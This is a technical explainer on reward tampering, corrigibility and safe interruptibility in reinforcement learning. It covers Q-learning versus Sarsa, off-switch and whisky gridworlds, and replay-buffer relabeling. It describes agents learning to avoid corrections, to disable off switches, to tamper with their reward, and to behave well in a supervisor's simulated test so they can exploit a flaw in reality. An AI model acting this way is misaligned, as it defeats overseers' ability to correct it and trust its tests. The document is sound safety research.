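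Another reason to begin with a TI-ignoring agent is that if an accident damages its reward function, the designer can repair the function without opposition. A TI-considering agent tries to avoid the accident, but if it happens anyway, the damaged function becomes the agent's current one, and the agent then has a reason to resist the repair.

An agent that foresees changes to its reward function will try to protect the function only if it scores outcomes with the current one. According to the 2018 report, a self-corruption aware agent that maximizes observed reward won't try to preserve its reward function. It correctly predicts that a changed function will lead to different choices, and it favors the change if those choices yield more reward.

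An agent that accepts correction may still not help with it. Everitt and Hutter call an agent weakly corrigible if it has no incentive to stop the user from updating its objective. A strongly corrigible agent also has an incentive to keep such updates possible, for instance by repairing a broken communication channel, and to avoid changes that are hard to reverse and that the user might later object to. TI-ignoring agents are weakly corrigible but may not be strongly corrigible. Suppose such an agent can start a diamond-making process that nobody can easily stop. It predicts that the user wants only a million diamonds and will change its reward function once it has made them. It starts the process anyway, because its current reward function values every further diamond. The user can then correct the agent, but the process will continue to make diamonds.

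Everitt and Hutter propose a partial combination that makes the direct-learning agent described earlier TI-ignoring toward changes in its own learning process. The agent would still have a reason to seek out good feedback, which a fully TI-ignoring agent lacks. If the learning process started to cause trouble, the user could replace it with one that always returns the current reward function, and the agent would not resist.

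### How real trajectories change the estimate

Experience can't confirm the TI-ignoring estimate. The agent crosses the switch expecting a diamond and ends up with a rock, and a system that learns from its prediction errors will treat the expectation of a diamond as an error. Everitt and Hutter warn that an agent may learn the TI-considering view by accident because it matches what actually happens.

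Whether the value estimate accounts for later changes to the reward function depends on what the model predicts. A one-step model takes a state and an action and predicts the next state. During a rollout, the planner supplies each action. If the plan is to cross the switch and take the diamond, the rollout ends with the diamond and the estimate stays at 0.9, even if the agent has taken the rock on every real crossing.

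Now suppose the model predicts a whole trajectory from the first move and is trained on records of what the agent did. In those records, crossing the switch leads to the rock, so the model predicts the rock and the current reward function scores the crossing at −0.9. The planner is therefore TI-considering, although the designer meant it to be TI-ignoring.

Mixed data give an estimate in between. If a fraction $p$ of the recorded crossings ended with the rock and the rest with the diamond, perhaps because the switch sometimes failed, crossing is worth

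$$0.9\,(1-p) - 0.9\,p = 0.9 - 1.8\,p$$

The path around the switch has a value of 0.81, so the agent starts avoiding the switch once more than 1 in 20 crossings have ended with the rock. If the switch delivers corrections, the agent has learned to avoid correction without anyone designing it to.

The value estimate at the end of a short rollout can cause the same problem. Suppose the designer takes stored trajectories from the original switch example, rescores them with the original reward function, and averages the returns that followed a press. The agent chose its actions after the press under the changed reward function, so every trajectory ends with the rock and the average is −1. A TI-ignoring planner needs the value 1, which is the return for taking the diamond.

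Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, analyze this difference for agents whose actions may not be the ones their policy selected. A supervisor might override the agent, for instance, or a robot might have a damaged motor. A function $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$ gives the probability that the agent actually performs action $a$ in state $s$ when its policy is $\pi$. The value of an action depends on what the agent does next, and the designer can draw that next action $a'$ from either of two sources:

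$$a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s') \qquad \text{or} \qquad a' \sim P_A(\cdot \mid \pi, s')$$

The left-hand choice gives the virtual policy value, and the right-hand choice gives the empirical policy value. The empirical value provably equals the ordinary value of the actions the agent actually performs, so it already includes the effects of every override and fault.

A changed reward function has a similar effect from the viewpoint of the original policy, which selects the diamond while the agent takes the rock. The virtual value of the press is 0.9 and the empirical value is −0.9. Langlois and Everitt describe situations that call for each kind. If a supervisor keeps a self-driving car on the road during training but won't be there later, the car shouldn't learn to rely on being rescued, so it should ignore the overrides. A robot that can damage itself should take the damage into account. (The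 next section covers which learning rules produce which estimate.)

A programmer can also make the opposite mistake and build a TI-ignoring agent by accident. Everitt and Hutter describe how this can happen with an agent meant to learn the intended reward function. If the agent computes its best guess of that function from the feedback so far and scores all predicted futures with it, it ignores everything it would learn along the way. To avoid this, the planner has to predict what the agent would learn on each simulated trajectory and use that in the score.

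### Choosing which effects the agent may count

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) generalizes the counterfactual estimate. A designer marks part of the world as delicate, meaning that it is hard to specify what reward it should earn and that deliberate action can easily harm it. The paper's examples include people's political beliefs and the program that computes the agent's reward. The agent then counts only the effects of its actions that reach the reward without passing through the delicate part.

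The planner predicts how the delicate part $Z$ would develop if the agent took some default action $\bar a$. It then computes the return of a candidate action $a$ as if $Z$ had developed that way, regardless of how $a$ would actually affect it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest obtaining these values for $Z$ by simulating a trusted policy, applying a rule for how $Z$ usually changes, or holding $Z$ at its present value.

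They classify current-reward optimization as an example of the last option, with the reward function as the delicate part. In the switch example, holding the reward parameter at its starting value means using the original function both to make the later choice and to score it, which gives 0.9, the TI-ignoring estimate. Simulating a trusted policy corresponds to the design described earlier, in which the agent predicts the feedback people would have given if it had behaved harmlessly.

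The worked example is about an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts, not about reward functions. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path gives 10, but a person is in the way, and the agent can barge them into a river. A standard agent does so and collects 10. A designer who anticipated this could subtract 11 for barging, bringing the total to −1, but the method is meant for cases where the right penalty is hard to specify.

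Farquhar and colleagues mark the person's position as delicate and hold it at "on the path". The planner then predicts that the short path will still be blocked after barging, so the agent takes the long path for a reward of 1. They also tested an agent that takes one action in ten at random. This agent occasionally pushes the person into the river by accident, sees that the way is clear, and takes the short path. Its average reward was 1.43, or 0.9 after the penalty for barging.

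A current-reward agent adapts in the same way if it presses the switch by accident, because it starts from the new situation at the next step. Farquhar and colleagues consider this desirable in many cases. For example, once the person is in the river, refusing the short path would help nobody. Adapting is less desirable when the reward function is what has changed, because the agent then adapts by taking the rock.

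The counterfactual values are also hard to obtain. Except for single-step effects, no amount of experimental data is enough to identify them, because the agent never observes the same moment under two different actions. The designer also needs a simulator or further assumptions about how the world works.

Even a perfect estimate removes only the agent's reason to influence the delicate part, and the agent may still influence it as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues show this with a simulated recommendation service that has ten types of user and ten types of article. Users become more interested in whatever the service shows them, and the system earns a reward for each click. Marking the users' preferences as delicate slowed the drift in those preferences with little loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because showing people anything changed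 their interests.

They call a part of the world stable if an agent with no interest in influencing it is unlikely to harm it. They suggest that stability may be a reasonable assumption for a reward function that designers can isolate. A switch on the shortest path to the diamond is not stable. A designer who uses a TI-ignoring agent therefore has to keep whatever sets the reward function away from where the agent works, even though the agent has no reason to tamper with it.

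## How Q-learning and Sarsa treat later changes to the agent

The designer of a planner decides whether it should predict how a changed reward function will affect its later choices. Whether a model-free learner accounts for such effects depends on which next action $a'$ the update rule uses in the learning target, $r + \gamma Q(s', a')$, which is the reward plus the discounted value of that action.

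Q-learning updates its estimates using the next action with the highest Q-value. Sarsa, named for the sequence it learns from (state, action, reward, state, action), uses the agent's own next action. If a supervisor overrides the agent, or a fault sends it left instead of right, the action its policy selected differs from the one it performed, and Sarsa could use either.

### Learning while a person interrupts

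Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, ask how a person could repeatedly stop a learning agent without teaching it to avoid being stopped. They imagine a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for bringing in a box from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, the operator has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so the trip earns nothing. The robot may learn to stay indoors, even though the designer gave the outdoor work a higher reward because it matters more.

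Their solution treats an interruption as a temporary change of policy instead of an event in the environment. In state $s$, the agent performs action $a$ with probability

$$\theta_t I(s)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid s) + (1 - \theta_t I(s))\,\pi(a \mid s)$$

Here $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ is the policy the operator imposes, $I(s)$ is the probability that the state calls for an interruption, and $\theta_t$ is a cap on that probability. The cap rises toward 1 over time, slowly enough that the agent can keep exploring. An agent is safely interruptible if its own policy $\pi$ still converges to the policy that would be best if nobody interrupted it again.

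Sarsa can learn to avoid interruption, as a small example shows. An agent with a discount factor of 0.5 can stay where it is for a reward of 0.9 per step, or earn 1 per step by visiting a second state, where an operator may force it to take an action that gives 0. Without interruptions, visiting is worth $1/(1-0.5) = 2$ and staying is worth $0.9/(1-0.5) = 1.8$. If the operator interrupts at least half the time, visiting is worth no more than 1.75. Sarsa then avoids the second state because it learns the value of what it actually does. Q-learning keeps visiting because its target assumes that it will take the best action there.

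Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. They fixed this with a simple change to Sarsa, called Safe Sarsa, which samples the next action in the target from the agent's own policy even when the operator has imposed a different one. They also constructed a safely interruptible version of an idealized, uncomputable agent that learns to act well in any deterministic computable environment. They left open whether methods that search directly over policies can be safely interruptible.

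### Three objectives that come apart

Langlois and Everitt generalized this setting with the function $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$ from the previous section, which gives the probabilities of the actions the agent actually performs. The function covers interruptions, forbidden actions, and a supervisor who inspects the whole policy before letting the agent proceed. In an ordinary decision process, $P_A(a \mid \pi, s) = \pi(a \mid s)$, and the usual objectives of reinforcement learning all lead to an optimal policy. Langlois and Everitt showed that these objectives no longer all do so when something modifies the agent's actions.

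Reward maximization looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \dots\,] \quad \text{with } A_t \sim P_A(\cdot \mid \pi, S_t)$$

Under this objective, rewards follow from the actions the agent performs. Evolution strategies optimize it by comparing the total rewards of policy variants, without evaluating individual steps. A policy satisfies the objective exactly when it is optimal for the process that includes the modifications (Proposition 1).

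Q-learning is based on the Bellman optimality equations:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right], \qquad \pi(s) = \arg\max_a Q(s,a)$$

$P_A$ doesn't appear in these equations, so they are also the equations of the underlying process without modifications. Their solution is therefore the optimal policy for that unmodified process, which is Proposition 2. The learner acts as if it will always do what its policy selects, even if its whole training history shows otherwise.

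Sarsa is based on the policy value equation, which replaces the maximum with an average over next actions:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\,\mathbb{E}_{a'}\left[Q(s',a')\right]$$

The policy again chooses the action with the highest Q-value. Virtual Sarsa draws $a'$ from the policy $\pi$, as Safe Sarsa does, and by Proposition 3 its objective also leads to the optimal policy for the unmodified process. Empirical Sarsa draws $a'$ from $P_A$, which means it uses the action that the agent really performed. By Proposition 4, its Q-values for a fixed policy are those of the agent's actual behavior:

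$$Q^{\text{EPV}}_{\pi} = Q_{\dot\pi}, \qquad \text{where } \dot\pi(a \mid s) = P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$$

Even so, empirical Sarsa accounts for modifications only from the next step on. It chooses the action with the highest Q-value as though nothing could modify that action.

Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways an agent might evade modifications. It can steer toward states where modifications interfere with it less, for instance by disabling an off switch. It can also shape its policy to avoid being modified in its current state, for instance by making its neural network look harmless to a supervisor who inspects it.

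| Algorithm | Next action in the target | May steer away from modifications | May shape its policy to escape them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | highest Q-value | no | no |
| Virtual Sarsa | sampled from the policy | no | no |
| Empirical Sarsa | the action performed | yes | no |
| Evolution strategies | none, uses the total return | yes | yes |

They infer these incentives from influence diagrams. *Discovering Agents* (2022) redraws their diagram, because a reader could take the original to mean that the agent observes the modification when it acts. In the new version, the agent observes only the state, and the modification influences which decision rule is best. The paper also argues that incentives inferred from such diagrams are reliable only if nothing in the system except the agent's decision rules adapts to the other parts. A reward model that keeps learning from the agent's data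 could break this condition. Propositions 1 to 4 don't depend on the diagrams.

### Whether training reaches these solutions

Langlois and Everitt also proved a convergence theorem for the general update

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\left(R + \gamma\, Q(S',A')\right)$$

in which almost any rule may pick $A'$, as long as the rule settles down during training. Suppose the learner keeps a table of Q-values, performs every action in every state infinitely often, and shrinks its step sizes at the standard rate. If some table satisfies the matching equation exactly, it is the only one that does, and the learner converges to it with probability 1. Q-learning therefore converges to the optimal values of the unmodified process, and so does virtual Sarsa if its random exploration fades out. Empirical Sarsa converges too, provided that its equations have a solution.

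Sometimes no stable policy exists. For example, suppose a single state has three actions and the discount factor is 0.9. Action 1 ends the episode with a reward of 2, action 2 ends it with a reward of −2, and action 3 gives a reward of 1 and returns the agent to the same state. The environment replaces action 3 with action 2, but only if the policy picks action 3 with certainty. While the policy mixes actions 1 and 3, action 3 is worth at least 2.8, so the policy should always pick it. Once it does, action 3 is worth only $1 + 0.9 \times (-2) = -0.8$, and the policy should switch to action 1. Empirical Sarsa therefore has no policy to converge to.

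The condition on exploration is also harder to meet than usual. Occasional random actions normally satisfy it, but here the modification might block the actions the learner needs to try. Orseau and Armstrong capped the probability of interruption for this reason.

### Off switches and whisky

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes two small grids in which the agent should respond to modification in opposite ways. In the off-switch grid, the agent walks to a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step. It must cross a tile that has a 50% chance of freezing it until the episode ends at step 100, unless it first steps on a button that prevents this. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which uses the same grid, the direct route takes 8 steps and earns 42 points if the agent isn't frozen, while the detour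 to the button takes 12 steps and earns 38. Given the risk of freezing, the direct route averages about −29 points, so a reward-maximizing agent presses the button, even though the designers want it not to.

In the whisky grid, a flask of whisky lies on the way to a gold coin worth 50 points. Drinking it gives 5 points but raises the agent's exploration rate to 0.9, so the agent acts at random most of the time and struggles to reach the coin. Here the designers want the agent to foresee the change and walk around the flask.

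Leike and colleagues trained two deep learning systems on these grids. A2C, a policy-gradient method, learned to press the button. Rainbow, which builds on Q-learning, ignored the button but drank the whisky. When they replaced Rainbow's Q-learning update with a Sarsa update, it avoided the whisky. It also avoided the whisky when they kept the Q-learning update but added up three observed rewards before bootstrapping, because those rewards came from steps the agent had taken, including any taken while drunk.

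Langlois and Everitt repeated both tests with simpler learners and a smaller whisky grid. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone and drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled the off switch and avoided the whisky. No algorithm both left the switch alone and avoided the whisky, as the designers wanted, because each one either accounts for modifications or doesn't. The results were consistent across runs, except that virtual Sarsa's behavior in the off-switch test fluctuated late in training, probably because its learning rate was fixed.

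A designer can make Q-learning ignore interruptions and still avoid the whisky by choosing which action's value it updates after each modification. Q-learning ignores an interruption only if it updates the value of the action the agent performed. Leike and colleagues had to alter Rainbow to do this, so that when an interruption forced the agent to go up instead of left, Rainbow updated the value of going up. If Q-learning updates the value of the action the agent proposed, it treats the modification as part of how the environment responds to that action, and so takes it into account. Q-learning would avoid the flask if the whisky's effect were recorded this way. Langlois and Everitt point out that this second method requires that the modification depend on the policy only through the action it chooses in the current state.

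### A supervisor who tests the policy first

Langlois and Everitt built an environment to distinguish empirical Sarsa from evolution strategies. In it, the modification depends on what the policy would do elsewhere. The agent chooses whether to do a task in reality or in a simulation, and one time in ten it ends up in the place it didn't choose. Completing the task gives a reward of 2 in reality and 0 in the simulation. Exploiting a flaw in the reward function gives 3 in reality and 1 in the simulation. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor makes the agent abort the real task, for a reward of −3.

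Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. The averages below follow from the rewards and the one-in-ten slip.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | reality | exploits | tries to exploit, has to abort | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploits | tries to exploit, has to abort | 0.6 |
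| Evolution strategies | reality | completes | exploits | 2.7 |

Q-learning and virtual Sarsa keep trying to exploit the flaw no matter how often the supervisor stops them. Empirical Sarsa predicts that the supervisor will stop it in reality, so it acts in the simulation instead, where nobody interferes. It doesn't take into account that behaving well in the simulation would let it act freely in reality. Evolution strategies do learn to behave well in the simulation so that they can act freely in reality, but they need far more training.

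An honest policy that always completed the task would average a reward of 1.8. Only evolution strategies earn more, by fooling the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably the most desirable of the four algorithms, despite their low reward, because their failed attempts make the flaw in the reward function obvious.

### On-policy and off-policy learning

Leike and colleagues explained their results by the standard distinction between off-policy and on-policy learning. An off-policy learner, such as Q-learning, can learn the best policy while following a different one, whereas an on-policy learner, such as Sarsa, learns the value of the policy it follows. This distinction does not imply that off-policy learners always ignore changes to the agent or that on-policy learners always anticipate them.

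Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample because it converges to the same values as Q-learning even though it is on-policy, since its next action comes from its current policy. These temporal-difference learners differ in whether the target assumes an action that the learner would choose or uses one that the agent performed.

On-policy methods also differ from one another. In another of Langlois and Everitt's tests, the agent chooses once among three actions with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, but it tends to perform the actions that its policy makes least likely. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa put all their probability on the best action and received an average reward of −0.46. Empirical Sarsa had no advantage because the task had only one step. Evolution strategies put most of their probability on the worst action and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE, the policy-gradient method described earlier, split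 its probability about evenly between the two better actions and averaged −0.54. Langlois and Everitt left a precise account of its behavior to future work.

### From changed actions to changed rewards

In all of this work, the reward function stays fixed while something changes the agent's actions. Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the operator has designed the reward function correctly. Neither paper tests an agent whose reward function changes, so extending the results to that case is an inference.

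In the switch example, taking the rock after the press is a modified action relative to the original policy. If the original reward function supplied every reward in the target, the theory would apply directly. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa would then value pressing at 0.9, like a TI-ignoring planner, and empirical Sarsa would value it at −0.9, like a TI-considering planner. Everitt, Hutter, Kumar and Krakovna make a similar connection in the 2021 version of their paper on reward tampering, describing Q-learning as TI-ignoring and suggesting that some variants of Sarsa may be TI-considering.

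An ordinary learner, however, receives the observed reward, which is 10 for the rock. Proposition 2 still holds, but the unmodified process now includes that reward, and the best policy in it is to press the switch and take the rock. Ignoring modifications doesn't prevent tampering here, because tampering is optimal even without modifications.

The designer thus has two independent choices to make: which reward scores each step, and which next action the target assumes. Together they determine the value of pressing the switch:

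| Reward in the target | Best next action by that reward | Action the changed agent will take |
|---|---|---|
| Observed reward | rock: $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ | rock: $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ |
| Current reward at the start | diamond: $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$ | rock: $0.9 \times (-1) = -0.9$ |

Taking the diamond at the start is worth 1 in every case, so the agent presses the switch only if it learns from observed reward. The assumed next action then makes no difference, because the changed agent takes whichever action scores highest under the changed function. (If one action in ten were random, the value of pressing the switch under empirical Sarsa would drop only to about 8.6.) Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa therefore tamper when they learn from observed reward. A different rule for the next action can't prevent this, because the agent still wouldn't observe the score of −1.

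Safe interruptibility does not make Q-learning accept corrections to its reward function either. In one version of the earlier example, crossing the switch on the shortest path to the diamond and the rock corrects the rock's reward from a mistaken 10 to −1. A Q-learner trained on observed reward can cross and get a diamond, worth 0.9, or go around and get the rock at the mistaken reward, worth $0.81 \times 10 = 8.1$, so it learns to avoid the correction. If the switch instead damages a correct function, crossing is worth 9 and going around is worth 0.81, so it learns to cross. It learns the wrong choice in both cases, but needs many episodes that each begin with the original function to do so. If a correction happens only once, the Q-learner has no chance to learn to avoid it.

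## Recomputing stored rewards in model-free learning

A Q-learner tampers in the switch example because its targets contain observed rewards. A designer can replace these rewards without giving the learner a model of the world. Many model-free learners store past transitions and train on them repeatedly, so the designer can recompute the reward for each stored transition with the current reward function.

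### The change to the algorithm

This record is called a replay buffer. Each entry holds a state $s$, an action $a$, the reward $r$, the next state $s'$ and an end-of-episode marker. At each training step, the learner draws a random batch of entries and moves each $Q(s,a)$ toward its target. Many entries come from a much older policy. An off-policy learner such as Q-learning can still use them, because its target depends on the best action in $s'$ rather than the action the old policy took there.

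When the reward function changes, the states and actions in the buffer remain correct, since the same action in the same state still leads to the same place. Only $r$ goes out of date. Relabeling therefore takes two extra steps, the second and the fourth in this list:

1. Act in the world and store $s$, $a$, $s'$ and the end marker.
2. Read the current reward parameter $\Theta_k$.
3. Draw a batch of entries from the buffer.
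4. Compute $\hat r = R(s'; \Theta_k)$ for each entry, ignoring any stored reward.
5. Move $Q(s,a)$ toward $\hat r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, then return to the first step.

Many systems score the state and action instead, as $R(s,a;\Theta_k)$, which makes no difference to the procedure.

The designer can also rewrite every reward in the buffer whenever the reward function changes and then train as usual, which often takes less computation. In *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and Taylor, 2024), the agent for a simulated running robot trained on 1,024 entries per step and received new feedback every 20,000 steps. With those settings, scoring each batch separately would take about 20 million reward-model evaluations between feedback sessions. Rewriting the buffer would take about a million at most, because the whole run lasts a million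 steps.

### Which function counts as current

In the switch example, the reward function changes during an episode. If the learner trains after every step, some of its training happens after the press, when the current function gives 10 for the rock. Those updates would push the value of pressing back up toward 9. The designer can avoid this by training only between episodes, using the reward function in force at the start of the episode.

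The agent can also learn a separate set of values $Q(s,a;\theta)$ for each reward parameter. It can learn them all from one buffer, because it can score any stored transition with any reward function it can query. At the start, the agent would act on the values for the original function, which assign 0.9 to pressing. After a press, it would act on the values for the changed function and take the rock. A TI-ignoring current-reward planner behaves the same way.

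If the change to the reward function outlasts the episode, relabeling works against the designer. The next relabeling uses the changed function, so it gives every rock in the buffer a reward of 10, including rocks the agent collected long before the change.

A relabeling learner also has less foresight than a planner. It can only score transitions in its buffer, so it learns that a rock scores −1 only after it, or another agent whose experience it shares, has taken one. Relabeling does remove the reinforcement, so an accidental press no longer makes the next press more likely. But it doesn't stop input tampering if the buffer holds camera images, because the reward function scores those images.

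### From Atari games to traffic lights

Researchers developed relabeling for agents that train while their reward model is still learning from people's comparisons of clips. The model may give the same event different rewards as new comparisons arrive.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained a deep Q-learning agent this way on nine games. Their buffer stored no rewards, so the reward model computed them from the stored observations, as in the five steps above. They also rescaled the model's output every 100,000 steps to keep its spread constant. This rescaling would have made stored rewards wrong even when the model's ranking of outcomes stayed the same.

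Rewriting the whole buffer became common practice with PEBBLE, an algorithm that Kimin Lee, Laura Smith and Pieter Abbeel introduced in 2021. PEBBLE first has the agent explore without any reward, so that people have varied behavior to compare. It then trains the agent with soft actor-critic, an off-policy method that learns a policy alongside its Q-values, and relabels all past experience whenever the reward model changes. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) states that learning can become unstable if the buffer still contains rewards from earlier versions of the model.

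*B-Pref* is a benchmark with two simulated walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, in which programs replace the human teachers. PEBBLE outperformed PrefPPO, an on-policy alternative, in most of these tasks. Both had the same exploration phase and chose clips to compare in the same way, but their underlying learning algorithms differed, so relabeling may account for only part of the gap.

Muslimani and Taylor tested relabeling more directly. Their method starts with 50,000 transitions from an agent acting at random, all labeled zero, the lowest possible reward. These transitions train the reward model and also go into the agent's buffer, where the latest reward model normally relabels them along with the rest of the data. In one experiment with a simulated walking robot, they left these labels at zero for the entire run, and performance suffered. This happened even though the labels were close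 to correct, since random behavior earns almost nothing on this task. The transitions also made up only about a tenth of the data by the end of the run. Tampered rewards could be much further from the correct values. The experiment covered only one task, though, and the harm could be larger or smaller on others.

RUNE, SURF and MRN, three algorithms from 2022 that build on PEBBLE, also relabel the full buffer. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic, 2026) uses the technique to control the lights at a simulated four-way junction. A language model compares stretches of traffic according to a user's stated priorities, such as cutting emissions without losing much throughput. The system collects new comparisons every 5,000 steps. After every update to the reward model, it relabels the buffer that its deep Q-learning agent trains on.

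*PrefMoE* (2026) uses a simpler, offline version, in which the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings. The reward model trains once on a fixed set of human comparisons, then labels every recorded transition before the policy starts to learn. The reward function doesn't change after that, so each transition needs to be labeled only once.

In all this work, relabeling served to keep learning stable or to supply missing rewards. The agents could not change their reward functions, so the results show that relabeling is practical but not how well it prevents tampering.

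### Correct rewards, outdated values

Relabeling corrects the stored rewards at once, but the Q-values still reflect the old rewards. Suppose a Q-learner has trained to convergence on observed reward in the switch example. It values the rock at 10, pressing at 9 and a diamond in either state at 1. The designer then relabels the buffer with the original reward function, which changes the rock's reward from 10 to −1. The learner repeatedly sweeps through the relabeled buffer with a step size of 0.5, updating the later state first each time.

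In the first sweep, the rock's value moves halfway from 10 to −1, reaching 4.5. That is still the best value available after a press, so the target for pressing is $0.9 \times 4.5 = 4.05$. The value of pressing therefore falls from 9 to about 6.5.

| Sweeps completed | Q(pressed, rock) | Q(start, press) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 6.53 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 4.05 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 2.48 |
| 4 | −0.31 | 1.69 |
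| 5 | −0.66 | 1.29 |
| 6 | −0.83 | 1.10 |
| 7 | −0.91 | 0.998 |
| Limit | −1 | 0.9 |

After three sweeps, the agent would choose the diamond over the rock in the second state. But it would keep pressing the switch until the seventh sweep, when the value of pressing drops below the 1 it could get by taking the diamond at the start. The last few sweeps lower the value of pressing only slightly because it settles at 0.9, just below 1. With a step size of 0.1, the agent would need 49 sweeps.

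If the learner updated the earlier state first, it would need one more sweep, because the first target for pressing would still use the old value of 10. On a longer path to the switch, updating earlier states before later ones would add another sweep for every step.

Deep networks take many more updates. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) needed to predict how a single new transition would change an agent's policy. One update barely changed the policy, and their standard setting for small grid worlds was 5,000 updates. They suggest choosing this number by adding an artificial transition that changes the best policy and counting the updates until the agent adopts the new policy. A designer could similarly estimate the lag after relabeling by changing some rewards in a copy of the buffer and counting the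 updates until the policy changes.

None of these updates requires new experience, so a designer who knows that the reward function has changed can stop the agent, relabel the buffer, train until the values settle, and then let the agent act again. Without this pause, an agent that learns while acting will follow the old values for a while.

Some buffers make the lag worse by drawing certain entries more often. Ibarz and colleagues' agent favored entries with large TD errors, but it recorded an entry's error only when it added or drew that entry. In the switch example, a learner that has converged on 10 for the rock records an error near zero. Relabeling raises the size of the true error to 11, but the recorded error stays near zero until the learner draws that entry again. The designer should therefore reset these priorities along with the rewards.

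### Target networks and multistep returns

Most deep Q-learning systems compute their targets with a second copy of the Q-network, called a target network, which is updated more slowly. This keeps the targets from shifting with every update, but it also preserves old values for longer. If the learner in the table refreshed its copy only after every fourth sweep, the rock's value in the copy would still be 10 for the first four sweeps, so the value of pressing would stay at 9. The learner would need eleven sweeps instead of seven.

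Ibarz and colleagues refreshed their target network every 8,000 steps. Muslimani and Taylor's agents moved the target network 0.5% of the way toward the main network after every second update. At that rate, an old value in the target network takes about 280 updates to lose half its influence, even if the main network has corrected it. A designer can shorten this part of the delay by copying the main network into the target network more often for a while after relabeling.

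Multistep returns rely less on old values. A two-step target adds up two rewards before it uses any learned value, so in the switch example it covers the whole episode. If the buffer contains an episode in which the agent presses the switch and takes the rock, the relabeled return is $0 + 0.9 \times (-1) = -0.9$. The value of pressing then drops from 9 to about 4.1, 1.6 and 0.3 over three sweeps, falling below 1 on the third.

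Part of that speed comes from using the rock that the agent actually took after the press, whereas Q-learning's one-step target would assume that the agent takes the diamond. The multistep learner is therefore closer to a TI-considering planner and could also learn to avoid a correction. Ibarz and colleagues combined one-step and three-step returns, and a learner that does this would fall somewhere between the two assumptions.

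Multistep returns also complicate storage. Some buffers save only the sum of the rewards over several steps, along with the first and last states. The learner can't recompute this sum without the states in between.

### Starting the values afresh

The designer can also discard the learned values and train new ones on the relabeled buffer. If every value in the switch example starts at 0, the first sweep raises the value of the diamond at the start to 0.5 and the value of pressing to only 0.225. Pressing still has the lower value after every later sweep, so the agent never prefers it. But the agent also has to relearn whatever the change in reward did not affect.

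A partial reset could keep some of that knowledge. In *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset for Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Heo et al. describe PoLiCER, which selectively resets its reward model and the associated Q-function depending on the Q-function's outputs. The reset is meant to correct overestimates that arise when the system overfits its earliest feedback. A Q-function left over from a tampered reward would also overestimate values, but Heo et al. designed the reset for honest feedback.

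Resetting relies heavily on the reward function because it is the only source of the new values. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) found that a reward model that worked well for the policy trained alongside it may fail to train a new policy from scratch. How badly it fails can depend on the model's design and on the trajectories it learned from.

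In a test of this kind, Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model from their best run on each game and trained a new agent on it. The new agents never did significantly better than agents trained jointly with their reward model. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, they did much worse, because they found behavior that earned high reward from the frozen model but lowered the game's true score. During joint training, a person could mark such behavior as bad soon after it appeared.

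These agents started with none of the earlier agents' experience. A learner that resets its values but keeps its buffer would start with experience of situations the reward model may have been trained on. It could still explore other situations, where the model's rewards are less reliable.

### On-policy learners

On-policy methods such as REINFORCE and PPO have no long-lived buffer to relabel. They collect a batch of experience with the present policy, use it for one or a few updates, and throw it away. Their updates assume that the actions in the batch occur about as often as the present policy would choose them. In an old batch they occur as often as the old policy chose them, and new rewards don't correct that. (Weighting each action by how much more or less likely it has become can help, but the estimates grow unreliable as the policies drift apart.)

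The designer has to score each new batch with the current reward function before the learner uses it. Early systems that learned from human comparisons used on-policy methods partly for this reason. According to Lee and colleagues, Paul Christiano and colleagues chose such methods in 2017 to reduce the effects of a changing reward function. These methods require the agent to gather much more experience, and Lee and colleagues designed PEBBLE to avoid this.

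If the agent presses the switch and takes the rock during a batch, the designer has to replace the observed reward of 10 with −1, the reward under the function in use when the episode began. The REINFORCE learner from the earlier section initially presses the switch half the time. After one such episode, the recomputed return of −0.9 lowers its probability of pressing to about 39%, whereas the observed reward would have raised it to about 99%.

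Rescoring is much slower to undo tampering that the agent has already learned. When the agent has a 99% probability of pressing, another rescored episode of pressing lowers that probability by only about a hundredth of a percentage point, because a softmax policy changes very little when the agent takes an action it was already almost certain to take. The agent learns much more from the rare episode in which it takes the diamond.

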